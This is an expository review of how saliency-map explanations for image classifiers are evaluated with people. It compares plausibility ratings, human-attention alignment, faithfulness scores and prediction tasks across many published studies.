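*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026) reports a study in which 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps. The maps covered 20 images, ten from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. Each image had three maps, one each from networks with ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training plus a step that blurs the network's early feature maps. The students saw all 60 maps in random order, without knowing which network had produced which. They rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

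The table shows their average ratings alongside two measurements of the networks. The faithfulness score comes from the ROAD test, and higher is better.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
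| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58 per cent found the blurred network's map the most comprehensible, 27 per cent chose the adversarially trained network's and 15 per cent chose the ordinary network's. They called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy", and one student wrote that the blurred network's map "better matches the object".

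These ratings can't show that one map is more faithful than another. The students saw an image and a map but not how the network behaved when the image changed, so they could only compare the map with their own idea of the object. Every map was the exact gradient of its own network, including its specks. The ratings therefore compare networks, and are higher for those whose gradients look tidy. The faithfulness scores hardly changed, while the sufficiency rating rose by more than a point.

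The trust statement is about the classification, not the map. Students' trust was about a point higher for networks that were ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. These adversarially trained networks are much harder to fool with altered images, which could justify the higher trust, but the students can't have had this in mind because they didn't know which network was which.

### Predicting what people will say

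Rating studies are slow and expensive to repeat. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2026), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues tried to automate them with PASTA, which consists of a large set of ratings and a program that learns to predict them. Twenty-four people rated the explanations that 20 methods produced for 1,000 images. Some of these methods produce lists of concepts instead of heatmaps. Each question received five answers, for a total of about 633,000 ratings.

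The raters answered six questions. The first was whether the explanation was consistent with how they would explain the predicted class, which is close to a definition of plausibility. The second was whether they could trust it. Two more were about how easy it was to understand, and the last two were about how much it changed when the image was perturbed.

To predict a rating, the program lays the heatmap over the image and passes the result to a pretrained model of images and text, which turns it into a list of numbers. A small network then converts these numbers and the class label into a score. The program receives no other information about the classifier, so it would give the same score to a faithful map and an identical picture drawn by hand.

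The program is a rather rough substitute for asking people. On new images and new methods, the best version's predictions for the first question had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common human answer. For the question about ease of understanding, the correlation was only 0.25. Individual raters' answers had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72 on the same two questions, but these figures probably overstate how well people agree, because each rater's own answer helps determine the most common one.

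Kazmierczak and colleagues recommend using the score together with a separate measure of faithfulness, and looking for explanations that do well on both. In one experiment, they used the program to choose the best-looking explanation for each image. The chosen explanations had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the methods together. The researchers concluded that explanations can become easier to interpret without becoming less faithful, but this is weak support because both correlations are close to zero.

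In their other experiment, Kazmierczak and colleagues changed RISE to weight its random masks partly by the predicted human rating and partly by the class probability. For one photograph, weighting only by the predicted rating raised that rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut the faithfulness correlation from 0.098 to 0.033. The resulting map left out some regions and added spurious ones. For a second photograph, faithfulness hardly changed. They warn that optimising a method only for human preferences would neglect what the classifier does.

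A low score can be misleading too. They applied the program to four sizes of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that maps based on activations, such as Grad-CAM's, scored worse for the larger versions. They suspect the cause is marks in the background, where some large transformers use patches to store information. If so, the marks may accurately show what the network is doing, and the map gets a lower score for including them.

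### Recording where people look and click

Researchers can also record which parts of an image people use and treat the result as a human heatmap. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used eye-tracking data for 144 ImageNet photographs from two tasks. In one, people named the object aloud as quickly as they could. In the other, they saw the class name and typed an explanation of why the image belonged to that class, as if for a young child. A blur of about one degree of visual angle turns the points where people's eyes rested into a smooth map.

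The two tasks produced different maps of the same photographs, so there is no single map of human attention for a heatmap to match. Liu and colleagues suggest that people look at just enough to name an object but take in as much as possible when they have to explain it.

Clicks are a more deliberate record of attention. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses maps in which a pixel's value is the probability that players clicked it. The clicks come from two games in which a player selects the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to identify the object from them. The partner is another person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, and the network VGG-16 in ClickMe, which covers 196,499. ClickMe players may therefore have partly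 learned what VGG-16 responds to.

The cheapest human maps are the boxes and outlines that localisation scores rely on, in which a pixel is either inside or outside.

The usual comparison is a correlation between the two maps. Because people don't fully agree with one another, Fel and colleagues divide it by the correlation between maps from two random halves of the players:

alignment = ρ(network, people) / ρ(people, people).

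The lower figure was 0.66. Of the 84 networks tested with plain gradient maps, DenseNet121 had the highest alignment, at 38 per cent, or an ordinary correlation of about 0.25.

People tend to click near the middle of a photograph, so a map can partly match their clicks without using the network. Fel and colleagues controlled for this with the average of all the ClickMe maps. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this fixed map.

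Blurring a heatmap can also raise its correlation with a human attention map, although the blur adds no information about the network. Suppose the human map for a row of five pixels is (0, 1, 2, 1, 0), which is smooth because of how researchers process eye movements. A heatmap with a single spike in the right place, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), has a correlation of 0.80 with it. Blurring the spike to (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0) raises the correlation to 1.

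A low alignment score is also ambiguous. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the comparison, scored only 22 per cent. This may be because accurate networks increasingly rely on different features from people, as Fel and colleagues conclude, but a noisier gradient would also lower the score.

### Fitting the explanation to human attention

Liu and colleagues adjusted the explanation method until its maps resembled the human ones. Their method combines the same feature maps and gradients as Grad-CAM, using only eight adjustable numbers. Four set the weights of positive and negative values in the gradients and feature maps, and the other four control two blurring steps. They fitted these numbers to maximize the correlation and minimize the difference between the two sets of maps.

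For two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, this raised the correlation with human attention in every case, to more than 0.7 for the maps from the explanation task. But faithfulness, measured with deletion and insertion curves, fell slightly in most cases. The journal version, *Human attention guided explainable artificial intelligence for computer vision models* (2024), reports that the method also increased users' trust but again reduced faithfulness.

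Liu and colleagues had seen an earlier sign of this result. When they ran the deletion and insertion tests on the human attention maps themselves, those maps did worse than Grad-CAM. People and classifiers were apparently using partly different features, so making the maps more like human attention made them less faithful to the classifier. Users would have trusted the new maps more, even though they would have learned less about the classifier from them.

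Networks that find vehicles in driving scenes gave the opposite result. Human attention maps did better than the existing methods on most of the tests, although the participants knew nothing about the networks. Fitting the method to human attention also improved plausibility, faithfulness and trust. Liu and colleagues think that people and these networks use similar features, which the existing methods failed to capture.

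Much of the improvement may come from blurring. For one of the two networks, YOLOv5s, blurring alone raised the correlation with human attention from 0.36 to 0.67, while the full method reached 0.69. It also raised the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.081, compared with 0.084 for the full method. Blurring therefore accounts for more than nine tenths of both gains, and Song and colleagues found that it improves results on related pixel-removal tests regardless of the map. Within the set of driving images, plausibility was only weakly linked to faithfulness, with a correlation of at most 0.18 for the insertion measure and no clear link for the deletion measure.

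### Training the classifier to use what people use

If a classifier recognises cows by the pasture around them, adjusting its heatmap to cover the cow makes the heatmap wrong, because the classifier still relies on the pasture. The same heatmap would be correct if retraining made the classifier rely on the cow.

Fel and colleagues trained networks with the usual penalty for wrong labels plus a penalty for differences between the plain gradient map and the ClickMe map at several levels of blur. A vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4 per cent.

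The higher alignment is weak evidence on its own, because the training rewarded it directly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* cites earlier work in which researchers manipulated gradient maps without changing the predicted label, so a network might learn to produce human-looking gradient maps while still using other evidence to classify images.

A separate experiment makes this less likely. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people photographs in which between 1 and 100 per cent of the important pixels were visible against a noisy background. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each photograph contained an animal. The networks then classified the same pictures. The retrained transformer's accuracy improved with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer used the pixels less efficiently. The training did not target this similarity, and the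 test doesn't involve heatmaps, so the result is better evidence that the classifier itself had changed.

### Clicks marked against a heatmap

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues reversed the comparison by using heatmaps to grade people's answers. They studied a network's internal features, which are patterns that some part of it responds to, rather than its class scores. Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with RISE heatmaps showing where. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph.

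The mark for a click depends on the new photograph's own RISE heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the click, and m the share whose value is no higher than the heatmap's mean. Then

score = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If m is 0.6, a click at p = 0.9 scores 0.875. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues call this the chance level, but random clicks would average 0.75 − m/2, or 0.45 in this example.

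This test scores clicks against a heatmap that nobody has shown to be correct. Colin and colleagues therefore scored the same clicks again using heatmaps from HSIC, another method that perturbs the image. The table gives the median scores for six vision transformers. The first two were trained on labelled images, and the others are foundation models trained on captions or on images alone.

| Network | Marked against RISE | Marked against HSIC |
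|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 |

Every score fell. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.714 (p = .111), which means that two unrelated rankings of six networks would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, about one time in nine. Colin and colleagues say that the broad order holds. Their main finding does hold, because ViT-B still scores higher than the four foundation models, which are the same size. But ViT-S drops from second place to fourth, below DINOv3 and CLIP.

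Part of the drop may have come from the hints, since participants had learned each feature from RISE heatmaps, which could have made their clicks fit RISE better than HSIC. The scores of 0.80 and 0.69 each measure agreement between people and one attribution method, so using them to judge how well people understand the network requires trusting that method.

In another part of the study, people described features in words and rated their own confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, although DINOv2 had the lowest click score when the answers came from RISE. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. This is also a reason to be wary of ratings like those for sufficiency.

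### What a mismatch can reveal

Plausibility still matters, because a faithful heatmap that nobody can read is as useless as an accurate printout of every weight in a network. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (2025), which deals with biomedical decisions, describes plausibility as important but not indispensable and treats faithfulness as a requirement. That priority seems right, because a viewer can learn to read an awkward heatmap but can't correct a false one by looking at it.

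The better argument for comparing heatmaps with human expectations is that a mismatch may expose a fault in the classifier. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) tested this with a variant of Decoy MNIST that has a small coloured square in the top left corner of every image. One network was trained on images in which the colour matched the digit, such as red for 0 and orange for 1, and another on images with random colours. Both networks classified more than 98 per cent of test images correctly when the colours matched the digits, so accuracy on those images did not reveal a fault.

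In the gradient maps, the highest-ranked pixel lay on the digit in 69.9 per cent of images for the network trained with random colours, but in only 4.8 per cent for the other network. A developer who expected a digit classifier to use the digit would have noticed this even without suspecting the square. The developer would have been right to be suspicious of the second network, because its accuracy fell from 99.6 to 46.1 per cent when the colours became random.

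This works only if the maps are reasonably faithful. A method that redraws the input would have marked the digit and the square for both networks. Mismatches can also be false alarms. Even for the sound network, the highest-ranked pixel was off the digit in three images out of ten. It was never on the square, so in those images it must have been on the plain background, where it could have been noise or evidence from a missing stroke.

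In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), surgeons tried several kinds of explanation for a system that recognises anatomy and gave saliency maps the lowest average satisfaction score. One complained that the map highlighted the most obvious anatomical boundaries more than the neighbouring areas, which are the most dangerous in surgery. A satisfaction rating counts this complaint against the heatmap, even if the system really does give those areas less weight. In that case, the map was faithful, and the surgeon had found a weakness in the system that its developers should test.

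## Testing whether heatmaps help people predict and correct a model

To test whether a heatmap taught people anything about a classifier, some researchers give them a task with right answers, such as predicting the classifier's output for a new image. They then compare the scores of people who saw different heatmaps or none. They use such tasks because a satisfaction rating has no right answer and so can't measure what people learned.

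Such tests are rare, though probably less rare than one widely repeated figure suggests. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, write that fewer than 1 per cent of explainable-AI papers test their explanations with people. The figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, who searched titles and abstracts in the Scopus database. Of the 18,254 explainable-AI papers they found, 253 mentioned testing with people. They read those 253 and found that 128 had run a human study, or 0.7 per cent of the total.

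The search required a word like "user" or "human" just before one like "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not look for "study", so it could miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 per cent. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which about one in five included an evaluation with users. *Position* (2026), a survey that left out conferences on human-computer interaction, found user studies in 11 per cent of papers. The 0.7 per cent is therefore best read as a lower bound. Even among the 128 papers, many only asked people whether they found a method explainable.

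### Choosing the better of two digit classifiers

In *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) asked 11 graduate students to pick the more accurate of two networks by looking at heatmaps. One network classified 97.7 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly. The other was a copy with a quarter of its weights randomly shuffled, which reduced accuracy to 79.6 per cent.

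Each question showed two digits, with heatmaps from both networks for each. The first network had classified only one of the digits correctly, and the second network only the other, so a student couldn't succeed by choosing the network that got more of them right. For each prediction, the students saw the digit and five heatmaps, each for a different class, starting with the predicted one. Blue marked evidence for a class and red marked evidence against it.

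The students used four methods: integrated gradients, occlusion, a method that scores groups of pixels, and Singh and colleagues' own method, ACD, which builds up important groups step by step. On MNIST, ACD did about as well as the others. On ImageNet, it was the only method to beat guessing, but its lead over the others was not statistically significant.

On MNIST, the 11 students each answered three questions per method, giving only 33 answers for each. Random guessing would get anywhere from about a third to two thirds of them right, so the study could hardly have distinguished between the methods.

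The students may not have relied only on the heatmaps, because each display also named the predicted class. A network that mistakes a 4 for a 9 seems better than one that mistakes it for a 0. A group that saw only the predicted classes would have shown how much this helped. Shuffling the weights may also have made the weaker network's maps messier, so students could have succeeded by picking the tidier maps. That rule would fail for the adversarially trained networks in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, whose maps people found clearer although the networks were less accurate.

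### Estimating how accurate a classifier is

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), 166 graduates in information or communication technology each saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class's images the network ResNet-50 classified correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

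| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong answers about single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both tasks, but significantly better than guided backpropagation only on the first. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust or satisfaction, so ratings alone would not have revealed Grad-CAM's advantage.

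No group worked without heatmaps, so the study can't show whether any of the maps helped. The error rates look slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, but that is a poor baseline. If the network classified three quarters of the photographs correctly, someone who marked every classification as correct would be wrong only 25 per cent of the time.

The displays also differed in how visible the photograph was behind the map. It was clear behind the Grad-CAM maps, faint behind the LIME maps, and absent behind the guided backpropagation maps. Every group saw the original photograph above each map, which may have reduced the effect of this difference.

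### Predicting the classifier's answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did include a group without heatmaps. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of about 240 for each of three pairs of classes:

- Huskies and wolves, with a network that had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass.
- Two families of leaves that people can't tell apart by shape.
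- Kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet network often confuses.

In each of three rounds, participants trained on five images shown with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. One group saw no heatmaps, and six groups each saw maps from a different method during training. Another group saw maps of what tends to draw the eye, made without the network, to test whether any map at all would make people pay more attention. Nobody saw a map during the tests, because a map can give away the network's answer without helping anyone understand it. For the dogs and foxes, the network was wrong about half the images, so recognising the animal wasn't enough to predict its answer.

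The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without heatmaps, averaged over the three tests. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
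| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last test on huskies and wolves, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1 per cent of the network's answers, compared with 62.9 per cent for people without heatmaps. This is good evidence that heatmaps can teach people a rule that they can apply to new images. The best method depended on the task, perhaps because a coarse Grad-CAM map can show snow but not the veins of a leaf.

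No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which regions of an image the network uses, but not which features of those regions matter. If the map highlights a fox's ears, a viewer doesn't know whether their shape, width or colour matters. To support this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike.

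That explanation is plausible, but three pairs of classes are too few to establish it. The network's mistakes about foxes may also follow no rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether a prediction was correct. Their 19 studies had 50 participants each and covered four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM. The images were ImageNet photographs and photographs of birds from 200 species. Most of the studies hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge.

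In one task, participants saw a photograph with the heatmap for the network's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions but also 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe predictions even when they are wrong. But people may tend to assume that a computer is right anyway, and no group did the task without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of this belief came from the heatmaps.

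In another task, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph, each for a different class. They tried to pick the map for the true class and the map for the network's prediction. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Participants had to pick | Photographs | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true class | Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
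| The true class | ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| The network's prediction | Birds | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| The network's prediction | ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misidentified a bird, participants using the heatmaps picked out its prediction about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they did no better than guessing at finding the true class.

A faithful heatmap only has to show which pixels the model relied on. If a network misidentifies a bird because of its beak, a faithful map highlights the beak, but a viewer needs to know about birds to see the mistake. Viewers' poor scores at spotting mistakes are therefore weak evidence that a map is unfaithful.

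In 2026 Tomczyk and colleagues published a pilot study that adapted both tasks. Their classifier encodes each part of a bird separately, so that the evidence credited to the wing, for example, can't come from the head. The 33 participants compared its explanations with Grad-CAM maps and explanations from two other part-based classifiers. In each task, every participant answered three questions about each type of explanation, giving 99 answers per type.

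| Explanation | Picked the true species | Choice matched the classifier's prediction | Judged whether a prediction was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| New classifier | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |

The last column averages the success rates for correct and wrong predictions, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

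Participants scored highest at picking the true species when they saw the new classifier's explanations, but the lead over Grad-CAM was far from significant (p = 0.81). Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that faithful explanations make a classifier's decisions easier to anticipate. The third column, which counts how often participants' answers matched the classifier's predictions, is weak support for this because participants were trying to name the true species.

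Grad-CAM was best for judging correctness, with an average of 64.6 per cent. Its average in Kim and colleagues' bird study was only 52.6 per cent, so results for one method can vary a lot between studies.

### Working together with a classifier

A heatmap might still improve decisions when people can combine it with their own knowledge. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants saw only this information, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, a map of the most eye-catching object that was made without the classifier, or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

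The photographs included some the network classified correctly, some it misclassified, and some altered almost invisibly to cause an error. The table gives the average share of correct decisions.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
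| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM or the map made without the classifier. One reason may be that people can compare the photographs with the image being classified. If the network calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, people can spot the mistake by looking at three photographs of lorikeets, while a heatmap may just highlight the bird.

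Of the two heatmap methods tested on dog breeds, extremal perturbation made people significantly worse than confidence alone, while Grad-CAM's one-point loss was not significant. Showing people similar photographs also made them significantly worse. Much of the loss came from altered photographs, where any explanation tended to make people accept the wrong label. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted to match how often each kind occurs, people shown similar photographs reached 82.9 per cent. A rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold reached 81.1 per cent, and people shown heatmaps or confidence alone did worse than the rule.

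Heatmaps looked more useful on unaltered ImageNet photographs. The threshold rule was right 80.8 per cent of the time, people with confidence scores 84.8 per cent, and people with the best heatmap 88.8 per cent. But people shown the map made without the classifier also beat the rule, by at least about 6 points. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from drawing people's attention to the object, which a map can do without any information about the classifier.

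Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 per cent, and the six who used similar photographs averaged 76.7 per cent. The groups are very small, but the results don't suggest that expertise makes Grad-CAM much more useful.

### Finding a shortcut nobody mentioned

In the husky and wolf study, people could learn the shortcut from examples, but in practice someone checking a classifier may not know that there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

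They trained networks to associate one class with a mark, which was a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the mark, they added it to images of other classes. They counted a network as faulty if it then predicted the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if the rate stayed below 10 per cent for every mark and class.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, then judged dog-breed classifiers. One of two randomly assigned groups learned that the classifiers might rely on shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, a measure of how much the network relied on named concepts, or predictions alone. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use.

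Only the concept method helped people detect the faulty networks, and only when they had been given the warning and the shortcut was visible. Adebayo, Muelly and Liccardi's team had studied debugging with people in 2020, in a setting where the shortcut was known in advance. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people in that study relied heavily on the predicted labels and much less on the heatmaps.

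Measurements of the heatmaps suggest that an unknown shortcut is so hard to find because a faulty network's map may look much like a sound network's when the image has no tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared such pairs of maps and found that the methods couldn't conclusively reveal the faulty network. When the image did contain a tag or stripes, the heatmaps could highlight them, but sometimes did so for a sound network too. The heatmaps were less effective for a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using heatmaps to confirm a suspected shortcut, with images that contain it and maps for the class associated with it.

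*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for how well explanations distinguish a network with a shortcut from one without. A good score would show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but a person with only one network to inspect might still overlook it.

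### Do automatic scores predict which maps help?

So far, deletion and localisation scores have been poor predictors of how well people do with a heatmap, so researchers still need user studies.

Colin and colleagues compared each method's deletion score with how much the method helped people. For the dogs and the leaves, some of the least helpful methods had the best deletion scores. Visual complexity, measured by how well the maps compress as image files, tracked helpfulness better for the dogs, where simpler maps helped more, but gave no clear result for the leaves.

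Localisation scores also correlated weakly, at best, with people's judgements. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 between three of these scores and the accuracy of people's decisions for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both image sets. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between localisation and people's confidence in a prediction.

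Kares and colleagues got more varied results with seven automatic scores. Guided backpropagation had the best average on four of them, including deletion, although Grad-CAM helped people most. Within each group, they also tested whether people estimated a class's accuracy better when its maps had better scores. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, as did better localisation scores for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. For several other scores, including insertion with LIME, better scores went with worse estimates.

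These links are less certain than they look from their p-values. Each group had many participants but saw the same 12 classes, so there were only 12 values of each automatic score to compare. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes. If the network happened to be very accurate on classes with large objects, people might have found those classes easier to judge for reasons unrelated to the maps.

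Faithfulness tests still have a purpose, because deletion scores are meant to measure whether a heatmap matches the classifier, and people can fail to use a heatmap that does match. But the weak correlations count against using automatic scores as a substitute for testing with people.

### What a null result can mean

When heatmaps don't help, the map may be wrong, or it may be right but badly displayed. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) similarly criticizes HIVE's tests of classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned examples. HIVE hid the strength of each match and grouped the examples by class, which is not how many of these classifiers work.

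The task can also be at fault if it requires information a heatmap doesn't contain, such as whether the network is right. Or participants may lack the knowledge to use the map, for example if they can't tell dog breeds apart.

Researchers could separate these causes by planting a shortcut, so that they know what the classifier uses. Groups of people trained with different kinds of help would then predict the classifier's answers on new images. The percentages below are invented to show the pattern each fault would produce.

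| Help during training | If the map is at fault | If the display is at fault | If the task is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Heatmap from the method being tested | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Heatmap known to be correct, drawn the same way | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| A sentence saying what the classifier uses | 85% | 85% | 60% |

If a correct heatmap helps but the method's own map doesn't, the method has failed. If only the sentence helps, the likely problem is either the display or that people don't know how to read it. Teaching half of each group to read heatmaps beforehand would show which. If the sentence doesn't help either, a heatmap probably won't. Showing another group maps made without the classifier, as Colin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues did, would test whether any gain came from information about the classifier.

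The study also has to be large enough. It would need nearly 1,500 independent answers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 65 per cent. The 2026 pilot collected 99 answers for each explanation in each task. With groups of that size, the improvement would have to be about 20 percentage points to have the same chance of being detected.
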